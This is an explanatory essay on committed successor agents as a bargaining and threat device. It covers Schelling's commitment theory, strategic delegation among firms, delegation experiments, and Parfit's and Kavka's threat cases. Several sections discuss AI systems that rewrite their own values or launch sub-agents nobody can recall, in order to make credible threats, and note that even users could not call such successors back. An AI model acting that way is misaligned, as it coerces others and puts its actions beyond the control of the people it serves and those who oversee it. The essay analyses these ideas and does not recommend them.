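# Committed successor agents as a bargaining and threat device

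## What a committed successor is and how it could give leverage

A committed successor is an agent that one party to a negotiation builds or sends in its place, and that nobody can later change or recall. It may be a new AI system, a sub-agent of an existing one, a computer program or a human delegate. It makes a demand or threat that would not have been believable coming from the party itself. The idea comes from bargaining theory, where economists since the 1950s have studied how negotiators can gain by giving up some of their options. Writers on AI safety have taken it up because AI systems may be able to give up options more thoroughly than people can.

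### Splitting $10

Suppose two parties have until a deadline to agree on how to divide $10, and both get nothing if they fail. Either can lower its demand at any moment, and neither is richer, more patient or better informed than the other. We would naturally expect each to get $5.

The rules alone do not single out an even split. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that every division within the range is better for both sides than no agreement. Whatever they settle on, at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it. The even split is a forecast that holds only as long as the two parties are alike.

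Now suppose that one party, the builder, sends a successor in its place. The successor can propose only one division, $9 for the builder and $1 for the other party, the target. The builder also ensures that nobody can reach or alter the successor before the deadline. The target can't negotiate, so it must choose between $1 and nothing. If it cares only about the money, it takes the $1, and the builder gets $4 more than it would have by bargaining in person.

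The builder could not have got this by talking. It could announce that it will accept $9 or nothing, but the target can reason backward from the last minute. If the target is still holding out for $5 at that point, the builder must choose between $5 and $0, and it will take the $5. The target can foresee this, so the threat gives it no reason to give way earlier.

Game theorists call this way of reasoning backward induction. One starts with the last decision, works out what the party making it would prefer, treats that choice as settled, and moves back one step. With the successor in place, the target decides last and prefers $1 to nothing. One step earlier, the builder foresees that the target will accept $1, and does better by sending the successor than by going in person. Schelling used a phrase from accident law to describe how commitment leaves the other side with the "last clear chance"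 to avoid the loss.

### Commitment, threat and credibility

A party makes a commitment by removing some of its own later options or attaching a penalty to them. In its statement on Schelling's 2005 Nobel prize, quoted by Indiana University, the Bank of Sweden credits him with showing that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes this true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At any price above $16,000, he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

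The leverage a penalty gives depends on its size. If the builder in the $10 split had only contracted to pay a stranger $3 for accepting less than $9, it would still gain $2 by accepting $5 at the deadline, so the target could hold out for $5. A $6 penalty would rule out the even split, but the builder would still settle for $7. Only a penalty of at least $9 would make every offer below $9 worse than deadlock. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) treats the firm commitment as the limiting case, in which the penalty on every other course is too large ever to be worth paying. A successor that is unable to accept less than $9 has the same effect.

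A threat is a statement that, if the target refuses a demand, the speaker will do something that leaves both of them worse off. "Give me $9 or I let the deadline pass" is a threat because the speaker would also lose if the deadline passed. Schelling distinguishes this from a warning, in which the speaker says he will do something he would want to do anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A threat is harder to make believable than a warning, which only has to inform, because the target knows the speaker would rather not carry out the threat.

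Commitment can turn a threat into something close to a warning. Once the successor is on its way, a threatener who says the successor will hold out for $9 is telling the truth. Schelling notes in a footnote that when the commitment comes before the message, the threatener first changes the incentives and then, in effect, warns the other side about them.

A threat is credible when the target believes it because the speaker would in fact carry it out. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) explains that the maker of a threat bears a loss only if the threat fails, unlike the maker of a promise, who bears one only if the promise succeeds. A builder who is sure that the target will give way therefore expects to lose nothing, however ruinous the act it has arranged, but it suffers the full loss if it has misjudged the target.

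Schelling and Slantchev both hold that a threat can work without hurting the target more than the threatener. In the $10 split, a refusal would cost the target $1 and the builder $9. The demand still succeeds because the target compares only what it would get by accepting and by refusing.

### The game of Chicken

The standard illustration of commitment is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other. Each most wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, the other can only swerve or crash, and so swerves.

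Slantchev assigns payoffs to an international crisis with the same structure, in which backing down replaces swerving. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 backs down | Player 2 escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 backs down** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 escalates** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

If neither player can commit itself, Slantchev's preferred prediction is that each escalates with a probability of one in five. At those odds, each player does equally well by escalating or backing down, so neither has a reason to change. They both escalate 4 percent of the time, and each player's average payoff is −0.2. Suppose instead that player 2 moves first and destroys its own option of backing down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Player 1 then gets −1 if it backs down and −5 if it escalates, so it backs down and player 2 gets 1.

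The $10 split has this structure too, if each party can either insist on $9 or settle for what the other leaves. They get $5 each if both settle, $9 and $1 if only one insists, and nothing if both insist.

### Four conditions

The successor wins its builder $9 only if four conditions hold. Each of the following cases, which range from human negotiators to AI systems, tests at least one of them.

First, the successor must be one that nobody can change. If the builder can still change it at the last minute, the target will wait for that to happen, and the parties are back at $5. Other people must be unable to change it too. In the house example, Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Likewise, a target who learns that some engineer can reset the successor will start negotiating with the engineer. This condition is hardest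 to meet just after a refusal, because the commitment has then failed in its purpose and both the builder and the target would like to undo it. The successor is irrevocable only if nobody can change it even then.

The target must also learn of the successor and believe what it learns. A target who thinks the $9 demand is a bluff will hold out for $5, and the builder will get nothing when it could have had half. Slantchev illustrates the failure to inform the target with the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which responds automatically to any nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, but which the Soviets haven't told the Americans about. Schelling pointed out that a target can exploit this condition by making itself unreachable or visibly too obstinate to listen. The target has to do this early, because disbelief won't protect it once it faces the committed agent.

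The successor also has to be in place before the target commits itself. If the target has already sent a delegate who cannot accept less than $5, the two fixed demands add up to $14 and both sides get nothing. The relevant order is the one in which the parties learn of each other's commitments, which may differ from the order in which they make them. Each may therefore hurry to commit before it has heard from the other, which can lead to a commitment race. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes such a race, in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent.

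The remaining condition is that the target must be the sort of agent that gives in to whatever it finds in place. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes such agents as choosing only by expected consequences, even if someone arranged their present options to exploit them. He calls them cowards, and also bullies, because the same reasoning leads them to threaten anyone who seems likely to yield. Not every target is like this. Schelling allowed that the seller of the house might withhold it out of spite, and a target could also have a standing policy of refusal, turning down the $1 because of how the choice came about. A builder who foresaw either response would have no reason to send the successor, since it would give up a likely $5 and get nothing.

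### Successors, self-alteration and promises

A builder might change itself instead of building a successor. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an essay from an online forum, treats both delegating to a successor and changing an agent's own values or decision rule as commitments an AI could make before bargaining starts. In the $10 split, both have the same effect, because a builder that had made itself prefer getting nothing to getting $8 would hold out as stubbornly as any successor.

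An agent that alters itself may carry the new preference into all its other dealings, and it no longer has the old preferences that would make it regret the change. An agent that sends a successor keeps its own preferences and can limit the rigidity to one negotiation. But because its preferences have not changed, it will want to recall the successor as soon as the target refuses, so it needs some outside arrangement that prevents the recall.

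A promise alone does not change the speaker's options. *Empty Commitments*, an October 2026 study of promises that AI agents make to their users, covers cases in which the agent cannot do what it promised. In one type, a third party would have to act and the agent cannot delegate the task, as when a chatbot says that a colleague will call back. The builder's spoken demand for $9 is empty for a different reason. The builder is able to let the deadline pass, but it will not want to when the time comes.

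Another option is to block some of an agent's actions without changing what it wants. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a scheme in which an AI agent that wants to use a software tool must first supply a formal proof that the step complies with a contract. A separate program checks the proof and carries out the step only if the proof passes. The scheme is meant to hold agents to agreements, but a contract that forbade accepting less than $9 could serve the same purpose as a committed successor in the $10 split, where holding out requires only that the agent not accept. A threat to inflict harm would need more, since blocking an agent's actions does not by itself cause the harm.

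### Why AI might make the device cheaper

Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. They can stake their reputations or sign contracts with third parties, but most methods are ambiguous or work only occasionally. Software could change this. Kokotajlo argues that an artificial agent might take on a devastating commitment just by altering its code, whereas humans cannot make themselves resolved for life at will. A builder that is itself a program could copy a standard negotiator, remove its ability to accept less than $9, and run the copy for a single negotiation. It would not have to find a suitable delegate or worry that the delegate might change its mind.

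Code may also make the commitment more believable, because a target that can read the successor's program can check the demand for itself. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz built a formal theory on this possibility in 2004, in which players commit to programs that can read each other's code. DiGiovanni gives subagents bound to auditable instructions as an example of a credible commitment that powerful AI systems might make.

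It is much less certain that real systems will offer such evidence. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that the parties may be unable to inspect all of the code, and that someone may modify it after the inspection. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, adds that a delegate which differs from its builder mainly in its goals may be no more transparent than the builder. In that case, the builder has only moved the credibility problem from itself to its delegate.

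If the obstacles are overcome, people represented by AI systems will have reason to want committed successors. Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect that assistants which are better at committing themselves will more often get what their users want, possibly at other people's expense, and they think this could lead to an arms race in commitments. Users would lose some control, however, because even they could not call back a successor bargaining for them.

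## Human bargaining agents with fixed instructions

People bargained through agents long before software existed. Lawyers, envoys, union officials and insurance adjusters all negotiate for someone else, often under limits they cannot relax. Economists have analysed such delegates since the 1950s and have also studied their bargaining in laboratory experiments, which makes them the best-studied kind of committed successor.

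### Two ways an agent adds bargaining power

Schelling describes two ways that hiring an agent can strengthen a negotiator's position. The negotiator can give the agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and let the other side see this. Or the negotiator can hire an agent who has their own reasons to hold firm.

To illustrate fixed instructions, he returns to the house worth $20,000 to the buyer. Suppose a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the directors cannot lawfully meet again for several months. A seller who knows this and does not want to wait must take the $16,000 or lose the sale. A messenger carrying a final offer has the same effect if the builder is too far away for new instructions to arrive in time. Governments can also gain from fixed instructions. If a law limits what American negotiators may concede on tariffs, and Congress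 will clearly not reconvene to change it, the negotiators' position is firm. Negotiators who are free to get the best deal they can may have to give way, because their partners expect them to prefer a concession to a breakdown.

Union officials sometimes create the limits themselves. In Schelling's example, a union wants a wage of $2 and expects the company to counter with $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that the company can afford $2, and even that any negotiator who fails to get it is incompetent. The officials then cannot accept less without losing their jobs or their control of the membership, so the company faces a strike that the union cannot call off.

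An insurance company is an agent with its own reasons to hold firm. A driver settling a claim out of court may threaten to sue, but the other side can guess that the driver would rather avoid the trouble. The insurer's threat is believable without special instructions because it will handle many more accidents, and if it backs down once, later opponents will expect it to do so again. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling gives the related example of a business that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency. The agency passes on the demand for payment, but the debtors can no longer reach the business with pleas or threats.

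Fixed instructions stop binding an agent if someone with authority revises them. The insurer's firmness, by contrast, depends on having a reputation to protect, and Schelling points out that this requires publicity. If outsiders cannot learn both what the insurer first demanded and what it finally accepted, it can give way in one case without weakening its position in the next.

### Strategic delegation

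In the 1980s, economists turned the idea into a formal theory of how firms compete, called strategic delegation. Owners usually leave decisions to managers. John Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) showed that an owner who cares only about profit can earn more by hiring a manager who also cares about something else, such as sales.

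Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price in dollars is 60 minus the total number of units they produce. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 20 units, the price is $20 and each firm earns $400. Now suppose owner 1 publicly promises its manager a bonus of $15 per unit and lowers the manager's basic salary to keep total pay the same. The manager will now produce more. Firm 2 sees the contract and cuts its own output, because extra units would only push the price down further.

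| | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither owner offers a bonus** | 20 | 20 | $20 | $400 | $400 |
| **Only owner 1 offers a bonus** | 30 | 15 | $15 | $450 | $225 |
| **Both owners offer a bonus** | 24 | 24 | $12 | $288 | $288 |

Owner 1 gains $50 from hiring a manager who does not share its goal, but owner 2 can do the same. When each owner chooses its best bonus given the other's, both offer $12 per unit and earn less than they would have with ordinary managers, and only the customers gain.

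When firms compete by setting prices, an owner does best with a less aggressive manager who is reluctant to undercut rivals, because a rival that sees one firm keeping its price up will usually raise its own. Corts and Neher (2003), in *Credible Delegation*, conclude that delegation can be a valuable and credible commitment in either kind of competition.

### When the target cannot see the instructions clearly

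The bonus works only because firm 2 knows about it. Michael Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked what happens when the other side cannot see the contract. Firm 2 then has to guess the contract's terms when it chooses its output. Since the real contract cannot affect that guess, owner 1 does best to pick the contract that is most profitable given firm 2's output. If firm 2 produces 20 units, a manager who produces 30 drives the price down to $10 and earns $300, while an ordinary manager would earn $400. Owner 1 therefore does better without the bonus. Firm 2 can work this out, and both firms produce 20 units. In Katz's basic case, hidden contracts lead only to outcomes that the parties could have reached without agents.

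In the $10 split, secrecy does less damage. Suppose again that each side can either insist on $9 or settle for what the other leaves. If the target expects the builder's delegate to insist, it settles for $1, and the builder does best to send a delegate who insists. The $9 demand can therefore succeed even though the target hasn't seen the instructions. But the target may instead expect the delegate to settle and insist on $9 itself, and then the builder does best to send a delegate who settles for $1. Both outcomes were already possible without a delegate. The builder sent one to guarantee itself $9, which hidden instructions cannot do.

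Even a small error in observing the commitment can cause problems. In *Commitment and Observability in Games*, Kyle Bagwell (1995) assumed that the second mover has a small chance of misperceiving the first mover's choice. For example, suppose owner 1 chooses a contract that leads to either 20 or 30 units, and firm 2 produces either 15 or 20. Before deciding, firm 2 receives a report of owner 1's choice that is correct 99 percent of the time.

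Suppose owner 1 is certain to choose 30 units, and firm 2 knows this. If a report of 20 units arrives, firm 2 will conclude it is one of the rare mistakes and produce 15 units anyway. Owner 1 can then switch to 20 units and earn $500 instead of $450, so it cannot be certain to choose 30. It can be certain to choose 20, because firm 2 will then ignore any report of 30 and produce 20 itself, and owner 1 would earn less by producing any other amount. As long as neither side randomises, the first mover's advantage disappears, even if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

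Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that most of the advantage survives if the players can randomise. The market example has an equilibrium in which owner 1 chooses 30 units 99 percent of the time and 20 units otherwise. A report of 20 is then as likely to be correct as mistaken, so firm 2 cannot dismiss it. Firm 2 responds by producing 20 units about half the time, just often enough to make owner 1 indifferent between its two choices. Owner 1 earns about $449 on average, almost exactly what it would earn if firm 2 could see its choice perfectly. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that games of this kind generally have such an equilibrium, and argued that it is the one to expect.

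A small chance that the target misreads the instructions seems much less serious for a builder than complete secrecy. Bagwell's result holds only if the target is so sure of what the builder has done that it ignores 99 percent accurate evidence. The result is also weaker in the $10 split, where insisting on $9 is already the builder's best choice against a target that settles. In both settings, though, the target must have some way to check the instructions, whether the successor is human or an AI.

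### Secret renegotiation

Showing the target a contract proves little if the builder and the agent can replace it privately. Once firm 2 has seen the contract for 30 units and cut its output to 15, owner 1 would rather have its manager produce less than 30. At 22.5 units, the price would be $22.50 and firm 1 would earn about $506 instead of $450. The owner can share the extra money with the manager, so both will sign a new contract. Firm 2 can foresee this and will ignore the published contract, as it would ignore a bonus it could not see.

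In the $10 split, the temptation to accept $5 comes only after a refusal. A delegate who earns nothing without a deal will then be as keen as the builder to accept.

The buyer's $5,000 bet has the same weakness, because the seller can pay the third party to cancel it. As Schelling explains, the forfeit would only move money from one person to another. If everyone concerned joins the talks, the range of possible prices is the same as before.

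One remedy Schelling suggests is for the buyer to bet with so many people that the seller could not afford to negotiate with them all. He also imagines firms that specialise in holding such contracts and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A target could not tempt such a firm with an offer in any single case, because the firm would lose more in future business than the offer was worth.

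Delay can also help. If rewriting the contract holds up the talks and the builder loses money while it waits, the builder will not call the agent back for a small improvement. The target has to concede something to avoid the delay, so the instructions remain partly effective.

### When both sides try to commit

Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are binding. When two members bargain face to face, whoever says them first wins. When they bargain by letter, each is bound on signing, but the other doesn't know it until the letter arrives, so both may sign incompatible demands and end in deadlock, with no sale. Schelling also observed that real negotiators are often unsure how strong their own commitments are, and Vincent Crawford showed in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) that this uncertainty can cause deadlock too.

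Crawford's model has two stages. In the first, each party either tries to commit itself to a demand or stays flexible, without knowing what the other is doing. A party that tries to commit does not yet know how much backing down would harm it. A union leader, for example, cannot be sure how angry the members would be about a compromise. In the second stage, each party learns how much backing down would harm it and decides whether to do so or stand firm. If the demands are incompatible and both stand firm, there is no agreement.

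A simplified version with the $10 split shows why rational parties take this risk. Suppose that an attempt to commit to $9 has an even chance of holding, and that a party whose attempt fails can back down without penalty. If only one party tries, half the time it gets $9 and leaves the other $1, and half the time they get $5 each. The party that tries averages $7 and the other $3. If both try, they have a one in four chance that both attempts hold and they get nothing, and a one in four chance that both fail and they get $5 each. Otherwise one attempt holds and the split is $9 to $1. Each party then averages $3.75.

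| | Target stays flexible | Target tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder stays flexible** | $5, $5 | $3, $7 |
| **Builder tries to commit** | $7, $3 | $3.75, $3.75 |

The builder and the target are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try, and a quarter of their negotiations end in deadlock. On average, each gets $1.25 less than if both had stayed flexible. This happens even though neither has misjudged the other or hidden what a deal is worth to it.

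More reliable commitments make deadlock more likely. If each attempt to commit holds with probability *q*, a party averages 5 − 5*q*² dollars when both try and 5 − 4*q* dollars when only the other party tries, so trying is better when *q* is below 0.8. If both try, they deadlock with probability *q*², which is 62 percent when *q* is 0.79.

When *q* is above 0.8, the game becomes Chicken, and each party wants to commit only if the other does not. They can avoid deadlock if something settles which of them will stay flexible, for example if one is known to have committed first. Otherwise, the equilibrium is for each to try to commit with probability 0.8/*q*, and deadlock happens 64 percent of the time, even if commitments never fail. A successor that nobody can call back has *q* = 1. This is ideal for a builder whose target has no such successor, but if both sides may have sent one, neither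 can count on the other's commitment failing.

The result depends on how commitment works. In Dutta's (2023) *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the strength of a commitment depends on what the parties demand. Parties who know each other well agree immediately, because they would renegotiate any plan that was bad for both. When parties lose a great deal by conceding, the model predicts a single division, the Kalai bargaining solution, in which their gains from the deal stand in a fixed proportion. But the model also has equilibria in which agreement is delayed.

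A single commitment can also cause a deadlock if it requires more than the other side can give. Suppose the seller would rather keep the house than take less than $17,000. An agent who can't pay more than $16,000 will then lose a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The builder can avoid this only if it knows roughly how much the target can concede, and negotiators usually try to hide that.

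### Experiments with human delegates

In laboratory experiments, talks failed more often when agents did the bargaining. The side that sent an agent got a larger share in some experiments but not in others.

The main evidence on breakdowns comes from Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), *Bargaining through agents*. People who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always find an efficient deal, yet real negotiations often collapse. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder suspected that the difference was due to agents, so they compared people who bargained for themselves with people who used an agent. Each side had private information about what the deal was worth to it. Those who used an agent set a price limit that the agent could not break, and had two minutes alone with the agent to discuss strategy before the agent went into a room to bargain.

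*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), a later study of delegated bargaining, reports that bargaining failed 6 percent of the time face to face and roughly 15 percent of the time through agents. Most of the increase came from the price limits. The failure rate was about the same whether agents earned a fixed fee or a commission. Agents on a fixed fee have no personal interest in the price, and the people who hired them compensated by setting tighter limits. The side with an agent got an even larger share when it could consult the agent four times instead of once.

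These failure rates show how much a delegate has to win to be worth sending. Someone who gets half of every $10 and fails 6 percent of the time averages $4.70. If the failure rate rises to 15 percent, they need about $5.53 from each successful deal to average the same amount. Modestly better terms would make up the difference, provided that the other side doesn't also send a delegate, since the two sides can't both get more than half.

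Most of the evidence on shares comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Responders still often reject offers of less than 20 percent of the sum, and about half of proposers offer an even split.

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, let players in the ultimatum game use delegates and found that proposers who did so got a larger share, whether delegation was compulsory or their own choice. A proposer's offer in this game is final even without a delegate, so the gain must have come from something else. Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, suggest that responders could no longer blame the proposer for a low offer, or did not want to punish the delegate. Putting someone else between the builder and the target may therefore make the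 target less likely to refuse out of spite.

Proposers may gain more in the experiment than they would outside the laboratory, because the experimenters paid the delegates with extra money. A real builder would usually have to pay the delegate out of the bargaining proceeds.

Delegation lowered the responders' share when proposers could not see what arrangement the responder had made with the delegate. These proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. Katz's argument suggests that hidden instructions should make no difference, rather than cause a loss like this one. In theory, a responder can gain a great deal from a committed delegate if the proposer knows about the commitment, because a proposer who knows that the delegate will reject anything below half has to offer half.

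Sutan and Vranceanu then tested whether a proposer could gain by pretending to delegate, in an experiment in Dijon with 255 participants. Each offer gave the responder either 80 or 30 of 200 units, and the responder could not tell whether a delegate had really made it. Without delegates, proposers chose the low offer 44 percent of the time and responders accepted it 54 percent of the time. When proposers could falsely claim to have delegated, many did, and responders accepted low offers more often. Responders accepted them most often when delegates could refuse the role of scapegoat, which 20 percent of delegates did. A target's willingness to give in may therefore depend partly on whom it holds responsible, even when nobody has made a commitment.

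Other experiments did not find that delegates help the proposer. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), proposers hired agents who competed for the work. Responders received significantly higher offers when proposers had to use an agent than when proposers decided for themselves. Choy and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to the responders' power to reject and to how the agents' contracts were set up.

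The 2022 study recruited participants online, and its agents had no stake in the result. Some proposers gave an agent a binding offer to pass on, and others only suggested one. The offers in both groups averaged about half of the total, and the study found no sign that having an agent made proposers more selfish. Other proposers set only an upper or lower limit, which the agents treated much like a suggestion as long as it left them room to choose. The smallest offer responders would accept was about the same in every version.

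People who can commit often do so cautiously. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let responders bind themselves, before the proposer made an offer, to reject certain proposals. This gave responders the same incentives as proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game, but the responders' demands were less aggressive than those proposers' offers.

*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) tested the theory of sales bonuses. Participants played the owners and managers of two competing firms, and each owner could pay its manager for profit alone or add a sales bonus. The theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, but they rarely did. They were right not to, because when only one manager had a bonus, the managers did not set their output as the theory predicts. An owner who offered the bonus could not rely on the rival firm to cut its own output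 in response.

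## Parfit's threat-fulfiller and the follower who cannot be called off

In these experiments, the worst result of a delegate's failed demand was a lost deal. When a threat of real harm fails, someone is left with a ruinous act to carry out after it can no longer do any good. In the 1970s and 1980s, several philosophers, often thinking of nuclear weapons, asked whether a rational person could go through with such an act, and whether it could be rational to become someone who would.

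### The island and the bomb

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines people who cannot deceive one another and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves, so none of them can make a credible threat. One of them could gain by becoming what Parfit calls a threat-fulfiller, a person who always carries out his threats, even when he believes doing so will be worse for him. He is otherwise self-interested, so he makes a threat only when he expects to benefit from it.

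Two such people share a desert island. One of them, the threatener, turns himself into a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other, his captive, to work for him by regularly threatening to set it off. The only limit on his power is that he must leave her life worth living, since otherwise she would have nothing to lose by refusing.

Killing the threatener would not free his captive, because the bomb explodes automatically unless he regularly dials a secret number. The number protects him from attack but does not make his demands believable. If she merely stops working, he has to set off the bomb himself. She believes he will only because he has changed his own character, which makes him both the builder and the successor.

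The captive can escape by using the threatener's own method of removing an option. She visibly becomes a threat-ignorer, someone who always refuses threats even when she knows that refusing will be worse for her, so she can no longer give in. The threatener can then see that his next threat would fail and that he would have to blow them both up. Since he makes threats only when they benefit him, he stops making them.

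Timing matters here, as it did in the $10 split. Parfit remarks that the threatener was foolish not to threaten in advance to ignore any such change in the captive. With that threat already in place, the captive would have had to expect that changing herself would lead to the explosion.

Then, by bad luck, the threatener forgets for a moment that the captive has changed. He demands a coconut she has just picked and repeats his usual threat. She knows that he will carry it out but refuses anyway, and he blows up the island.

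Parfit thinks the captive was right to become a threat-ignorer, because she accepted a small risk of death in return for almost certain freedom. But he thinks her refusal to hand over the coconut was irrational, since she knew it would kill her and help nobody. He calls this "rational irrationality", meaning that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Similarly, if the captive could become a threat-ignorer only by convincing herself that ignoring threats is always rational, she would have good reason to acquire that belief, but that would not make it true.

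In another of Parfit's examples, the change lasts only a few minutes. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens the safe that holds his gold. The police are fifteen minutes away, and giving up the gold might not help, because the robber would still want to kill the witnesses. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He begs the robber to kill the children he loves, and the robber, who can no longer get anything by threats, has every reason to leave. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

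### If everyone changed

In an appendix, Parfit asks what would happen if everyone could become both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer. A threat-fulfiller gains most when nobody else ignores threats, and gains less as others learn to ignore them. A threat-ignorer only avoids losing to threat-fulfillers, so she never ends up better off than if nobody had changed. At the start, each person does better by acquiring both dispositions. Once everyone has them, threats are useless but somebody may still make one by mistake, as on the island, so everyone may be worse off than before. The reason is much the same as in Crawford's model, where each negotiator gained by trying to commit.

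The weak may be an exception. The strong can exploit them with mere warnings, because the strong may lose nothing by harming them. If the weak had weapons that would destroy both sides, they could protect themselves by becoming threat-fulfillers, but this would stop working if the strong became threat-ignorers.

All this assumes that everyone can see everyone else's dispositions. In reality people can see them only partly, and Parfit points out that carrying out or ignoring a minor threat would not prove much. Someone who only wanted the reputation would accept that small harm too, so an observer would still doubt what he would do when the harm was great. Parfit adds that a threat-fulfiller should welcome perfect lie detectors, since they would reveal his disposition.

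### Kavka's retaliation-agents

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka had already found a similar gap between forming an intention and acting on it. In his example, a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. But retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and could endanger the whole human race.

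Kavka argues that it would still be right to form the intention to retaliate. The intention has effects separate from those of the act, and if it deters the attack, nobody retaliates. But a leader who is both rational and good cannot form it. To intend something rationally is to be disposed to do it because of one's reasons, and this leader sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. Making a vow would not change those reasons. He might therefore have a duty to corrupt himself, for instance through a re-education programme that left him caring more about revenge than about innocent lives.

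He could avoid this by giving someone or something else control of the weapons. Kavka notes that theorists of conflict had considered two kinds of "retaliation-agent": people known to be eager to punish the offence, and machines programmed to respond automatically. Kavka adds a third, the defender's own altered future self, for cases where neither of the others is available. Parfit's threatener, who changed his own character, is an agent of this third kind.

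The choice of agent affects what the builder has to intend. The philosopher David Lewis's *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) lists automatic retaliation among the ways to deter an attack without intending to retaliate. A leader with a machine that retaliates automatically does not have to become vengeful or resolve to do anything after the attack. He still has to decide whether to switch the machine on, knowing what it will do if deterrence fails.

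### Gauthier's defence of following through

David Gauthier, a Canadian-born philosopher who tried to derive morality from rational self-interest, argued in a 1984 paper on nuclear deterrence that if a policy of retaliation is rational, the acts it requires must be rational too. At the time, he also accepted that the captive acts rationally when she refuses to give up the coconut.

Kavka's toxin puzzle shows the attraction of this view. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is good at detecting intentions, and you can keep the money without drinking. In the morning, drinking will bring you nothing except a day's illness. Kavka concludes that drinking would be irrational, which makes it hard for a rational person to form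 the intention and get paid.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, replies with a kind of committed machine. Suppose you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight. If the scholar would accept this as proof that you intend to drink it, you would surely put up with an uncomfortable night for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be better to decide to drink the toxin and spend the night in bed. On this view, rational agents who can see each other's intentions don't need committed successors.

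Lewis answered the 1984 argument by pointing out that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. One can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second, even though the first may cause the second. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, adds that the policy can succeed without the act. The disposition protects the agent, and the acts that follow from it are unwelcome side effects. The same reply works for the couch example, which shows that the million dollars is worth a day's illness, but someone who already has the money and is not strapped down can still avoid the illness.

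By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about threats, though not about promises or the toxin. He compares a threat with an agreement between two farmers. One needs help with his harvest this week and assures his neighbour that he will help with hers later. Even after keeping his word, he is better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone. But someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier concludes that keeping the assurance is rational and carrying out the threat normally isn't. A rational person who understands this cannot sincerely make the threat.

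Gauthier allows an exception for general policies. Suppose that a threat wins $10 when it succeeds, costs $50 to carry out and succeeds nine times in ten. Ten such threats will on average bring in $90 and cost $50. After carrying out the one that failed, the threatener is still $40 better off than someone who never makes threats, so he thinks it can be rational to follow through. A firm might have such a policy for retaliating against competitors who cut their prices.

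The exception does not cover what Gauthier calls an "apocalyptic threat", which the threatener would lose more by carrying out than the whole policy could ever gain him. Such a threat may look worthwhile beforehand because it is very unlikely to fail. If it does fail, though, the threatener can see that he would have done better with no policy at all, and he has no reason to carry it out. Gauthier adds that the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resistance, in which case threats might work only on people who are not fully rational.

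Parfit used the island case to test a version of this revised view, on which it is rational to act on a disposition as long as acquiring it has made one's life go better overall. The captive in the original story no longer has to refuse, because becoming a threat-ignorer is about to get her killed. But suppose the same disposition had saved her life some time earlier, and a rescue party has just landed, so she will soon be free if she gives up the coconut. The disposition has still been good for her overall because of the extra years she has lived, so Gauthier's view still implies that she should refuse and die.

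Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be worth having at the moment of acting. The captive could then hand over the coconut, but people could also break their promises whenever being trustworthy no longer benefited them. Gauthier's theory of morality was supposed to rule that out.

I think Parfit has the stronger argument only if the question is which acts are rational, because the two sides hardly differ on what is advantageous.

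 Both accept that the captive gains by becoming a threat-ignorer and that the coconut then kills her.

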